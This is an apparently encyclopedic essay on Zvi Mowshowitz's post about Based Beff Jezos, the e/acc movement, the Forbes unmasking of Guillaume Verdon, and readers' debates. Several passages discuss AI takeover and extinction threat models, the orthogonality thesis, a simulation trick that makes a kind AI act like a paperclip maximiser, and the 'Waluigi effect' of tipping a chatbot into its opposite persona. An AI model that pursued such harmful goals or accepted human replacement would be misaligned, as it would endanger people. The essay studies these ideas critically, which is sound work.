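# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists"

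## Effective accelerationism and the Forbes report, 2022 to December 2023

"Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists" is a blog post that Zvi Mowshowitz published in early December 2023, a few days after Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with a new AI hardware company, ran the pseudonymous Twitter account Based Beff Jezos. Under that name, Verdon led effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants the world to develop technology, and AI above all, as fast as possible. Mowshowitz condemned Forbes for naming Verdon, then spent most of the post on Verdon's aims and on the movement's treatment of people who worry about AI.

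Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, covers AI news in long, usually weekly round-ups. He fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, but he strongly supports most other technologies, including nuclear power.

### How e/acc began

Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, in a tweet he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, tells the story sympathetically. Early in the pandemic, a handful of people with pseudonymous accounts had started meeting late at night in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. Many of them worked at large technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work.

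The name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and that counts the danger from advanced AI among its main causes. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos recalled in a Twitter Space in early 2023, according to a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He also earnestly wanted a culture in which talented people would build things instead of sinking into despair, as friends of his had from reading so much about AI catastrophe.

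His co-founder, who posts as bayeslord, gave a political reason. bayeslord took the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" as a recommendation of worldwide surveillance and a world government. Bostrom had argued only that, if some future technology made mass destruction easy, keeping civilisation stable would require very strong policing and global governance. bayeslord admitted to "super paraphrasing", but the fear was evidently real, and it explains why the founders heard proposals to slow AI down as attempts to gain control.

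The investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took part in the same conversation and called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist." He said that growth had stagnated since the 1970s and that politics in a society without growth becomes a fight over who gets what share. Asked whether that was e/acc, Jezos replied, "Nailed it." Andreessen later put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, as did Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. According to The New Atlantis, the movement also caught the attention of Notion's co-founder Chris Prucha and the science investor Jim O'Neill. Andreessen's summary doesn't mention thermodynamics or minds that might succeed ours, so someone could accept all of it and still reject most of what Jezos and bayeslord had written by then.

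### The argument of the 2022 Notes

The accelerationists' fullest statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points on Jezos's Substack. Its subtitle refers to "a physics-first view", and the argument starts with physics. Studio Dirt, a culture newsletter, traces the movement's canonical Substack texts back to July 2022.

The opening idea is dissipative adaptation, which Jezos and bayeslord take from the physicist Jeremy England. Matter that sits in a flow of energy rearranges itself in ways that let it capture more of that energy and give it off as heat. They derive this from results by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Crooks's relation, in its simplest form, is

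P(forward) / P(reversed) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the total entropy (roughly, disorder) that a process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is exponentially more likely than the same process running backwards, which is why eggs break and do not reassemble.

Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work). This goes further than Crooks's relation, which compares a process with its reversal. The relation does not rank different futures by how much energy each consumes, and an outcome that would dissipate a great deal of energy can stay improbable if no easy path leads to it. England's own proposal concerns particular systems under particular kinds of driving. The first step of the argument therefore starts from real physics but overextends it into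 a law about history.

The same principle is then applied to life. A living thing burns free energy to maintain itself, and copies of it burn more, so replication is "more optimal" thermodynamically and evolution becomes a special case of the principle. Verdon later put this more simply in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, saying that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. Intelligence is then the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, because it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources. Consciousness, on this account, appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. All of this is still an attempt at science, though the claim about consciousness is asserted without argument.

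The argument relies on analogy when it reaches capitalism. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. They compete for resources, and markets direct those resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is "hence a form of intelligence", an idea credited in a footnote to Nick Land, the British philosopher behind the older accelerationism.

The case against central control also draws on Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If half of a population grows at 1% a year, the other half grows at 3%, and offspring take after their parents, the average starts at 2% and begins to rise by 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster half becomes a larger share of the population. If the rates were 0% and 4%, the average would begin to rise four times as fast.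 Jezos and bayeslord apply this to companies, cultures and technologies. They argue that regulation slows adaptation because regulators like low variance, which makes a system easier to steer. They add that steering fails anyway because the people at the top see only part of the system, their models of it are crude, information degrades on its way up, and a corrupt centre corrupts everything below it. In the 2023 Space, Jezos offered Covid as his example. China chose one policy for the whole country, while the American states tried different policies and, he said, found a good trade-off sooner.

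These are empirical claims, and economists have long made versions of them. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means only success at multiplying, so a weed can be very fit. Selection also needs survivors, so variety helps when one firm or state can fail and the others carry on, but much less when a single failure destroys them all. Jezos partly conceded this when he told the Space's listeners that variance brings "more potential for downside, sure".

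The points up to here are descriptive. The recommendation is that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. This is a value judgement, and a change of vocabulary makes it easier to accept. In the opening points, matter captures free energy and converts it to entropy, but here civilisation converts free energy to "utility". The new word assumes that the result is good, which physics doesn't establish.

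A reader who commented beneath the *Notes* illustrated the objection with a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, explaining nitrogen mineralisation and saying the universe wills that the nutrients in her body feed younger living things. Even if his chemistry is perfect, it gives nobody a reason to let her die. Jezos and bayeslord have a partial reply, that higher intelligence will win out statistically whether or not anyone approves. But that is a forecast, and if it were as secure as they suggest, it would be hard to see why a movement on Twitter is needed to bring it about. Verdon's answer to Lex Fridman was that pessimism about the future makes a bad one more likely, and optimism makes one less likely.

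The last step concerns the substrate, the material that a mind runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos counts himself a post-humanist because he thinks intelligence will have to move to a non-biological substrate to reach the stars. The *Notes* liken alarm at this prospect to the mistake of putting the Earth at the centre of the cosmos. They also predict, without offering evidence, that conscious intelligences will outcompete "zombie" ones, which lack consciousness, so nobody need fear the latter. The indifference to substrate is a moral position, which no result in thermodynamics could establish or refute. The main question in Mowshowitz's post is whether it commits Jezos to accepting human extinction.

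Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, was harsher about the whole argument. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, she treats the theorems as name-dropping meant to impress technologists who trust whatever sounds scientific. That seems too dismissive of England's and Fisher's results, which are genuine, but about right as a description of their role in the argument.

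The founders' stated politics were milder than the movement's cosmology. Both said repeatedly that they supported work on alignment, which means making AI systems serve human ends. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord, who referred to it as reliability engineering, calling it "valuable work." They objected to choosing a direction out of fear.

### The autumn of 2023

E/acc drew interest beyond a corner of Twitter because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought AI to the attention of the general public. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in May the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement that named extinction as a risk from AI. E/acc's supporters, who called such people "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists), now had prominent opponents. The musician Grimes, who was friendly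 with the founders, had warned them that spring that they were "freaking people out."

On 16 October, Andreessen published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, described a 5,200-word text in 15 parts, with line breaks like a poem's, that attacked the "lies" of technology's sceptics and envisioned 50 billion people settling other planets. Andreessen adopted the e/acc term "techno-capital machine" and listed Jezos and bayeslord among his patron saints. He also wrote that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI are a form of murder. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected Andreessen's claim to stand outside politics. The charge of murder was a more immediate concern for people who wanted AI developed more slowly, because it came from one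 of the industry's richest investors.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had a deal to return. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism (EA), and many accelerationists saw the firing as an attempt by EA to wreck the company in the name of safety. Mowshowitz thought the accelerationists consistently misread the episode. White objected to treating EA and e/acc as the only two sides in arguments about AI, but that framing persisted and brought the name e/acc to a much wider public.

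### What Forbes published

On Friday 1 December, Forbes ran Emily Baker-White's article "Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?". The article identified him as Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google before leaving to found Extropic, which designs AI chips based on thermodynamics. In an interview, he told Baker-White that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the ferocity of the persona was "what gets algorithmically amplified".

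To identify Jezos, the reporters first matched details he had let slip about himself to public facts about Verdon. Then the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given under his own name. The center found that the speaker in one Jezos recording was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else.

A number like that is normally a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the recording fits Verdon than it fits some other speaker. An investigator still has to combine it with the other evidence. If Verdon had been one of a million equally plausible people, the comparison would have left odds of only about three to one in his favor. If the biographical details had already narrowed the field to a hundred, the odds would have been close to 30,000 to one. The identification therefore depended a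 good deal on the earlier detective work.

Mowshowitz writes that Forbes identified Jezos "using voice matching software", which is true but incomplete, because the software confirmed a suspect the reporters already had. Others told it the same way. Lex Fridman suggested to Verdon that the match had come mainly from his voice. Verdon agreed about the match, but also listed filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and his private Facebook account. Deana's newsletter item from the same days, *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, is closer, with "voice forensics and web sleuthing".

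Verdon told Fridman that on the Thursday before publication, the first reporter was missing some of the information, but colleagues then pooled their notes and had everything. The reporters contacted his investors, who asked him what he was going to do. He decided to get ahead of the story by disclosing his company and announcing that he was Jezos, because "they had me cornered".

### The argument over the naming

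Forbes justified the article by saying that Jezos's growing influence made his identity a matter of public interest. Most people who wrote about the article called it doxxing, which means revealing a pseudonymous writer's identity against their wishes.

Mowshowitz opened his post by saying that nobody should doxx anyone, even a person whose policies you believe are likely to kill you and everyone you love. He briefly gave one reason, that there is nothing wrong with a pseudonym that has "a cumulative reputation". Someone who has posted under one name for years can lose standing by being foolish or dishonest, so the pseudonym already provides much of the accountability of a legal name. He did not address the claim of public interest. He seems to have made no exception for dangerous ideas, even for Jezos, who he thought was promoting about the most dangerous ideas there are.

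Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs under his first and middle names, had a personal stake. He had taken down his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2020 when The New York Times planned to print his surname. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305* he said that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues, but announced a small boycott. He had blocked Baker-White on X (formerly Twitter), would not link to Forbes for at least a year and would never give its journalists an interview. He wrote that people had excused his own exposure because he had revealed his name elsewhere, but that even those people should agree that this case crossed a line, since Forbes had identified Jezos with voice recognition. The contrast is weaker than he supposed, because the search began with things Jezos had disclosed about himself, but it still holds in part, since hinting at details of your life reveals less than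 publishing your name.

The angriest protest was *Thot Police*, by Mike Solana, who edits the technology publication Pirate Wires. He saw e/acc as a joke that some powerful men happened to like, and thought Forbes had gone after a founder with 50,000 followers to frighten other anonymous posters away from Andreessen and Tan. He also accused Baker-White of hinting at white supremacy by bringing in Land, whom she described as discredited for his embrace of racism. Mentioning Land was fair, since Jezos and bayeslord credit him in their footnotes, but borrowing his view of capitalism does not implicate anyone in his views on race. Solana's larger argument was that America's founders wrote political essays under pseudonyms, and that the consequences of public dissent, on public health for instance, had driven many writers to do the same in recent years.

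Verdon's own testimony counts against Solana's claim that Jezos was too minor to be worth naming. He told Fridman that many executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about their moves, and that exposure would show them where to apply pressure. The risk of pressure is a serious argument for leaving him alone, but the community's influence on executives is close to Forbes's reason for naming him. Readers of the Jezos account also could not see that the man urging everyone to build AI faster was starting a company to sell hardware for it. Forbes would have found it difficult to report that commercial interest without naming him. None of this settles whether the public's curiosity outweighed Verdon's wish to have his ideas judged apart from his career, but the case for publication was better than its critics allowed.

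Mowshowitz wrote that he had "yet to see anyone, at all" defend the decision. That may be true of what he had seen, but it overstates how uniform the reaction was. Solana's article, which Mowshowitz quotes, says in its first paragraph that Alex Konrad, a Forbes journalist who contributed to the Forbes report, had since defended it on X. The article is dated 2 December, days before Mowshowitz's post (Pirate Wires, 2023). Konrad was defending his own work, and opinion outside the magazine may have been nearly as uniform as Mowshowitz found it. Another defence was that printing a name without an address or phone number is not doxxing. Mowshowitz had apparently seen this argument, because his post tells anyone who does doxx people to admit it "rather than denying it".

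## What the post says Jezos wants, and the readers who disagreed

Mowshowitz put his central charge in a heading, "Beff Jezos Advocates Actions He Thinks Would Probably Kill Everyone". He wrote that Jezos is openly fine with that outcome and "believes that would be good, actually".

According to Mowshowitz, Jezos expects roughly the same outcome from AI as the doomers do, and is pleased about it. By contrast, someone who rushes to build AI because he expects it to go well may be making a terrible mistake, but he still wants people to live.

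Mowshowitz's claim about Jezos and extinction changes over the course of the post. The heading is true only if Jezos thinks his programme will probably end in extinction. To be "fine with" extinction, he only has to not mind it, while to think it good he has to prefer it. Mowshowitz makes a much weaker claim when he defends Forbes. Baker-White had written that Jezos believes growth, technology and capitalism must come "at the expense of nearly anything else", and Solana complained that she never defined "anything else". Mowshowitz thought the phrase fair and included the risk of human extinction among the things Jezos would accept. But a person can accept a risk without thinking the outcome likely or good, as people do when they drive to work despite some risk of dying on the way.

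### The evidence

Mowshowitz relied on Jezos's tweets, his own judgement, and another critic Eliezer Yudkowsky's understanding of Jezos's position. Mowshowitz was "rather confident" that Jezos would consider the description accurate. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He also founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where Mowshowitz republishes his posts. The most substantial objections to the charge came from readers there. One thought a tweet that Mowshowitz had offered as evidence implied "some trans-humanist position, not necessarily extinction".

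The post's opening also mentions people who would wipe out everything of value "in the name of their thermodynamic God". The term is Jezos's own. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes him telling those who hope to build an artificial god in the human image that "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." He clearly ranks something above humanity here. But the line is weak evidence for a belief about extinction, because it doesn't mention anyone dying and ends with "We are not the same", a stock internet joke.

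Mowshowitz did not extend the charge to the whole movement. He wrote that surveys showed only a small minority, "perhaps roughly 15%", of those willing to put e/acc in their Twitter profiles endorsing Jezos's position. He believed most of the others wanted people to survive but had not properly thought such scenarios through. He does not say who ran the surveys, how many people answered or what they were asked, and the source of the figure has not been traced. The wording matters because far more people would probably agree with "I would accept AI successors to humanity" than with "I would accept the death of everyone alive". Some of the 15% may also have been joking, since the movement began partly as a troll. The figure is best read as Mowshowitz's impression that few accelerationists want what he thinks Jezos wants.

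### Yudkowsky's point about facts and values

Yudkowsky said he could in theory debate Jezos, but that it was unclear what they would debate, because they did not seem to disagree about which actions cause which outcomes. Mowshowitz shared this understanding, writing that Yudkowsky points at the outcome and says it's terrible, while Jezos says "Good."

Mowshowitz argues only briefly here, calling Jezos's plan a mind-blowingly stupid way to arrange the atoms of the universe because the result "would not provide anything that I value". Testing can't settle this disagreement because it is about what is worth wanting. If two engineers both expect a bridge to fall and one of them wants it to, loading the bridge won't resolve their dispute.

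Mowshowitz still wanted Jezos to debate someone. A reader gave a good reason to hold a debate, which was that it might be quite valuable even if the two sides ended up agreeing about the outcomes. If Mowshowitz was right about the 15%, most people with e/acc in their profiles would have learned from such a debate that their founder expected them to die.

Readers also discussed a statement, very probably written by Yudkowsky, of what a different accelerationist might say. The speaker predicts, "as an empirical fact about the universe", that AIs built on almost any design will "care about other sentient minds as ends in themselves". He also predicts that humanity's descendants will raise every human who asks, and only those who ask, to equality with themselves, and will forbid slavery wherever they govern. He calls all this a crux, meaning that he would back off if someone convinced him that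 AIs would not turn out this way.

A person who held that view could campaign for exactly the same policies as Jezos, and Yudkowsky would have plenty to debate with him. One LessWrong reader said he more or less held this view, with some caveats.

The distinction is sound, but Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz were too quick to conclude that Jezos differed from them only in his values. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* predicts that "zombie" intelligences will lose out, which is a claim about facts, and it bears on whether the future would contain anything Mowshowitz values. Even if no humans survived, a universe full of curious, happy machines would be a different loss from one full of machines that feel nothing. One reader who saw the zombie passage quoted in the comments wrote that it looked like "one central crux right there".

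### Consciousness

The reader who quoted the passage thought the post showed "a great deal of incuriosity" about Jezos's views and gave too much space to what Yudkowsky thought they were. He recommended the *Notes* instead, in which Jezos and bayeslord say they want to carry "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. He called the accusation that Jezos doesn't care about consciousness "literally entirely false". Another reader thought the public argument had become so bitter that Mowshowitz could spend a long time on Jezos's position and still get it wrong.

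Someone else replied that Jezos deliberately hides his meaning under irony and technical language, so that the quoted text has several possible readings, only some of which involve consciousness. Deliberately or not, the phrase about the light is ambiguous in this way, because it joins consciousness and intelligence with a slash, as if they were interchangeable. By his own standards, a universe of brilliant machines with no inner life would be a catastrophe if he mainly values consciousness, but a triumph if he mainly values intelligence. His prediction about zombies lets him avoid choosing, because if it is right, the two will always occur together.

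A reader who asked for evidence for the prediction said that the opposite view had none either, and that people might settle the matter by experiment. Another reader argued for Jezos's side. He thought evolution gave us consciousness because it was the shortest route to our abilities, so conscious systems probably have an advantage. But evolution had to work with animal brains and engineers do not, so their shortest route may be different. The same reader conceded that fun and happiness probably confer no great advantage. Conscious machines could therefore win the competition and still lead miserable lives.

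Another commenter argued that the first AI with general abilities like a person's seems unlikely to be conscious, so anyone who wants to preserve consciousness has a reason not to build it as fast as possible. This seems right. Jezos's concern for consciousness clears him of wanting a dead universe, but it also makes his hurry harder to justify, because he would be risking what he values most on a guess about whether AI will be conscious, and nobody could undo the result if he guessed wrong.

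### Markets and alignment by default

The fullest defence of Jezos came from a LessWrong reader's friend, who belonged to neither camp. The reader shared it with permission and stressed that it was not his own opinion. The friend called e/acc a philosophy of alignment by default, the belief that advanced AI will turn out to serve good ends without special effort. In e/acc's case, markets do the aligning. Human extinction would be an enormous economic loss, so someone who trusts markets will not expect acceleration to cause it. The friend added that Jezos had said he did not think AI would kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness in it would have lower value.

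The last step doesn't follow as it stands, because wars and famines lower the value of the world and happen anyway. The argument needs a mechanism that gives someone a reason to prevent the loss, and the market is supposed to be that mechanism.

Markets do this badly for disasters larger than the companies that cause them. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can add $3 billion to its value with a project that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Its shareholders can lose at most $100 billion financially, so the risk costs them about $1 billion on average and the project looks profitable. They would also die, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But the company's accounts don't include the harm to the other eight billion people, and nobody could collect damages afterwards.

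Another difficulty is that the markets Jezos and bayeslord describe in the *Notes* reward whatever is useful to civilisation, which may not be what is useful to people. For now the two largely coincide, because people do most of the work and all of the buying. If machines could do both, civilisation could keep growing without us. The friend's defence works only if human survival counts as part of civilisation's utility, and Jezos and bayeslord never commit to that.

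The friend's other argument was that Jezos's critics ought to agree with him. Many effective altruists are utilitarians, who count welfare equally wherever it occurs, including in shrimp, and many LessWrong regulars think a human mind could one day run on a computer. The friend said that people who believe these things can hardly object to a man who doesn't think humanity is special. He quoted an acquaintance who called the quarrel "transhumanist infighting".

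This is partly right. If an asteroid killed every human, to use one of his examples, most people in either camp would presumably be glad that some conscious machines survived. But utilitarians who count every mind equally still count the billions of human ones, so they aren't indifferent to killing people. They would need to be very sure of an enormous benefit before they accepted the deaths of everyone alive, and most would look hard for a way to get the benefit without the deaths.

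### The orthogonality thesis

The reader who largely accepted Yudkowsky's imaginary position saw a possible source of alignment by default other than markets. He thought intelligence itself brings good values, and said his real crux was the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's name for the claim that a mind of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay clever. Yudkowsky's older essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* makes a stronger version of the claim, that all possible minds include "at least one mind with almost any kind of logically consistent property".

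The reader doubted that this was a valid way to think about real agents and cited an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Someone who would "love to not believe" the thesis read the essay and was disappointed, because Aaronson only explained why he wanted the thesis to be false and suggested that human intelligence and human goals go together to some extent. The disappointed reader replied that evolution gave people goals that suit living with one another, and that no such process has shaped AI. Another reader pointed out that even among humans the fit is imperfect, which is why societies have prisons.

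In another comment, a reader argued that the thesis cannot be completely false. Even if every superintelligence were kind, someone could put one in a simulation without its knowledge and ask it, moment by moment, what an imaginary AI that wanted only paperclips would do next. If a machine outside the simulation carried out each answer, and the kind AI's memory was then reset, the whole system would behave like an AI that wanted only paperclips. A superintelligence might see through the trick and refuse to cooperate, but the example still makes it hard to believe that great intelligence and harmful behaviour could never occur together.

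But accelerationists don't need to claim that a mind that cares about nothing but paperclips could never exist. Another reader observed that the thesis might be false only in the sense that such minds are very unlikely to arise, and that intelligent aliens would plausibly have curiosity and some social emotions. The person who gave the simulation example had anticipated this, and asked why anyone should expect the methods companies actually use to train AI to produce considerate minds.

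Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since collected the usual answers in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the danger of superintelligence. Optimists say that an AI would have to value novelty, or it would get stuck in ruts. They say it would also value beauty, since mathematicians use their sense of beauty to make discoveries, and fairness, because an AI that lied and cheated would get a bad reputation and lose chances to trade. As their title indicates, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument about novelty. The argument about fairness resembles the friend's faith in markets and has a similar weakness, since an AI would have reason to protect its reputation only while it needed the people who might refuse to deal with it.

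One reader suggested that systems with final goals, meaning fixed goals they want for their own sake, have to spend resources maintaining those goals and will lose out to systems that pursue goals only as means to something else. Someone replied that an AI that pursues a harmful aim competently enough to eliminate humanity is dangerous whether or not the aim is final. The first reader agreed, but noted that the suggestion is also a problem for people focused on AI safety, because their hope of building an aligned AI that then keeps everyone safe depends on the AI being able to keep the goal its makers gave it.

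This shows that an accelerationist can want humanity to survive and have a theory, though a shaky one, of why it will. It doesn't establish what Jezos believed about orthogonality.

### What the *Notes* support

The charge combines three claims that are easier to judge separately: that minds need not be biological, that machines will replace humans, and that the replacement is good.

Jezos and bayeslord believe that minds don't have to be biological. Many of their opponents agree, including the reader who said he would be fine existing as an upload, a copy of his mind running on a computer.

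They are much less clear about replacement. They write that nature will statistically favour higher forms of intelligence, and that we would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself". A fork often kills off the older branch, as happened to the Neanderthals, but not always, since chimpanzees are still here. Jezos calls himself a "post-humanist", which is ambiguous too. Transhumanists usually hope to improve human beings while preserving some version of them, whereas posthumanists want descendants that leave humanity behind. But the reader who was happy to be an upload thought Jezos would call him posthuman. If Jezos does use the word that way, people might become the machines rather than die to make room for them.

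Jezos and bayeslord approve of the move to new substrates and want to hasten it, but they say nothing in favour of anyone's death. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, which is hostile to Silicon Valley's posthumanists, separates them from philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want there to be no more creatures like us. The posthumanists want our species to disappear by giving way to a new one. The charge of wanting human extinction fits Jezos only in this second sense, if it fits him at all. When Mowshowitz writes that Jezos would "wipe out all Earth-originating value", he is giving his own judgement of the successors.

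The *Notes* therefore don't justify the heading in Mowshowitz's post, since they contain no estimate of the chance that everyone will die and no statement that this would be good. They do support a narrower but still serious charge. Jezos and bayeslord value human beings as carriers of intelligence and consciousness, and if conscious machines could carry both further, their principles give no reason to object to the loss of the humans. Mowshowitz's "fine with that" is a fair description of those principles, though Jezos may have had other values that he left out of the *Notes*. When questioned in a later debate, he briefly admitted that he valued more than free energy and growth for their own sake, as Mowshowitz acknowledged in a footnote to *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*.

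The tweets may have been more explicit, and people do believe things they leave out of their manifestos. But the imaginary speaker's promise to back off suggests a simple test. Someone could have asked Jezos whether he would stop if he became convinced that AI would kill everyone and leave nothing conscious behind, and then whether he would stop if the AI that killed everyone were conscious. If his answers differed, they would have shown where he disagreed with Yudkowsky.

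### The physics the post leaves alone

Apart from the joke about a thermodynamic god, Mowshowitz hardly mentions the physics on which Jezos and bayeslord base their argument. He doesn't need to if the disagreement is about values, because facts alone can't establish what ought to be. David Hume made this point, and the commenter's story about the doctor applies it.

A critic who had listened to Jezos and his supporters in Twitter Spaces reported that, when someone raised this objection, they answered that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This answer repeats the forecast in the *Notes*, and the same reasoning would justify pursuing an outcome Jezos plainly doesn't want. On the usual understanding of the second law of thermodynamics, the universe is heading in the very long run for a uniform state in which nothing can live or think.

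In an earlier LessWrong discussion of the *Notes*, one reader suggested how intelligent people arrive at such a view. They start with things they like, such as knowledge and prosperity, and notice that these tend to go with greater use of energy. Energy use is easier to measure, so they begin to judge the world by it. Eventually they forget it was only a stand-in and favor it even when it conflicts with what they originally cared about. He therefore thought correcting the thermodynamics would miss the point, since it would produce an equally strange philosophy with slightly better jargon.

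The physics may still be worth correcting, because it is a large part of what makes the view look like more than a preference. Another participant in that discussion noted that thermodynamics describes which way a process tends to go but not how quickly. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, yet diamonds turn into graphite too slowly for anyone to see it happen. In chemistry, a reaction that releases its energy too fast is an explosion. The study of reaction speed is called kinetics, and he had never seen an accelerationist mention it, which is a considerable gap for a movement whose one distinctive demand is speed.

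## What the post says about the movement's rhetoric

Mowshowitz wrote far more about how accelerationists argue than about their physics. He complained that they make enemies of people who agree with them about nearly everything except AI, and he argued that this would hurt them once the wider public took an interest.

### Meme or movement

In his attack on Forbes, Solana had written that e/acc was "not even a movement", only "a funny, technologically progressive meme". Mowshowitz called this gaslighting and listed things that memes do not do. They do not declare everyone who disagrees an enemy, or demand that others treat those people as criminals. They do not ask people to say which side they are on, put "badges of loyalty" in their profiles or write several manifestos. They do not have persecution complexes, which Roon, a pseudonymous Twitter user who works at OpenAI, had noticed among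 accelerationists. Nor do they describe opponents as members of a cult, as Solana had just done in the passage Mowshowitz quotes by remarking that EA increasingly appears to be one.

A LessWrong reader was unimpressed by the list because groups that share a meme "certainly do all these things". The reader doubted that Solana was being honest, but saw little point in arguing over the word "movement". The reader thought a rare meme could turn the people who take it seriously into "rude unthinking fanatics" before it created any movement.

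That is a fair point about the word, but the founders had been recruiting from the start. Jezos's first tweet about e/acc, quoted in The New Atlantis, ended "We hope you join us in this new endeavour." Forbes collected some of his later definitions, including "a memetic optimism virus", "a meta-religion" and "not a cult". *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a sympathetic post on the forum The Motte, called it an "irreverent Twitter meme movement", which is probably the best description. Mowshowitz still had good reason to press the point, because a supporter who can call e/acc a joke whenever someone challenges it never has to defend what the manifestos say.

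### EA turned upside down

Mowshowitz explained the hostility by calling e/acc "functionally a Waluigi" to EA's Luigi. He meant that e/acc reaches its positions by reversing EA's, and he thought this accounted for much of the movement's toxicity too. In Nintendo's games, Luigi is Mario's good-natured brother and Waluigi is Luigi's spiteful rival. Many LessWrong readers already knew the name from the "Waluigi effect", a hypothesis that training a chatbot to play a well-behaved character makes it easier to tip the chatbot into playing that character's opposite.

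The comparison fits more than the name. Effective altruists give money away, whereas accelerationists, according to Mother Jones, want every dollar of tech money to go back into tech companies. Accelerationists also want AI to arrive sooner and under less supervision than many effective altruists do. Inversion would also explain why the two sides find it so hard to compromise, since a group that defines itself against a rival weakens its reason to exist when it concedes a point.

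But many of e/acc's ideas predate its quarrel with EA. Low (2023), reposting an article by Kevin Roose of The New York Times, traces its dislike of regulation to ordinary techno-libertarianism, and other tenets to the Transhumanists and Extropians, earlier Silicon Valley subcultures that also resisted attempts to contain technology. People could reach those views without inverting EA. Many supporters also had their own reasons. Andreessen worried about stagnation, and The New Atlantis presents accelerationism as a corrective to years of "doom and gloom" in the technology industry. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) included an invitation to a colloquium on machine consciousness, which suggests a supporter drawn to e/acc by a longstanding interest in new kinds of mind.

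The inversion is also far from complete. A true opposite of EA would oppose malaria nets, which no accelerationist seems to do. Jezos and bayeslord said they supported work on alignment, one of EA's main causes. Citation Needed points out that effective altruists also push for AI development, only more slowly. In *The real AI fight*, Doctorow (2023) went further, writing that the two camps were "in vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid", meaning the belief that larger language models would lead to a superhuman mind. AI's later progress has made that belief much harder to call stupid, but he was right that the camps shared it.

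The Waluigi comparison describes the movement's manners fairly well but its ideas poorly. It also can't show that any of the ideas are wrong, because someone who always takes the opposite side from an opponent will sometimes be right. Mowshowitz conceded that the pattern is common, writing that America's two main parties are to some extent Waluigis to each other and that one of them would still win the next election.

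### "E/acc" or "decel"

His most practical criticism was of accelerationists' habit of asking people whether they are for acceleration or are a doomer. He noted that "decel" was increasingly replacing "doomer", apparently because "doomer" was no longer insulting enough. He thought accelerationists were counting on nobody wanting to be a decel. But he estimated that most of the people they called decels were more in favour of technology than at least 95% of the population. He described these people as libertarian types who had noticed a few particular dangers ahead, and told accelerationists they were "mostly your natural allies".

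The label "decel" produces some odd groupings. The cryptocurrency podcast Bankless interviewed Verdon in February 2024, and the show notes for *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* list the podcast's AI safety episodes under the heading "The Decels". One of the four guests listed is Paul Christiano, whose research sped up AI. He helped to invent the method of training on human feedback that made ChatGPT usable.

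Mowshowitz added that anyone who asks the binary question is almost certainly a full accelerationist, because anyone else "would ask a better question". This is too strong, since reporters were soon using the same division simply to explain the argument to outsiders. A week after the post, Robison (2023) wrote in Fortune that factions were forming in Silicon Valley, with "doomers" in one camp and e/acc "on the flip side". By then the framing had spread to people with no stake in it, which is arguably worse for Mowshowitz's side than if only its opponents had used it.

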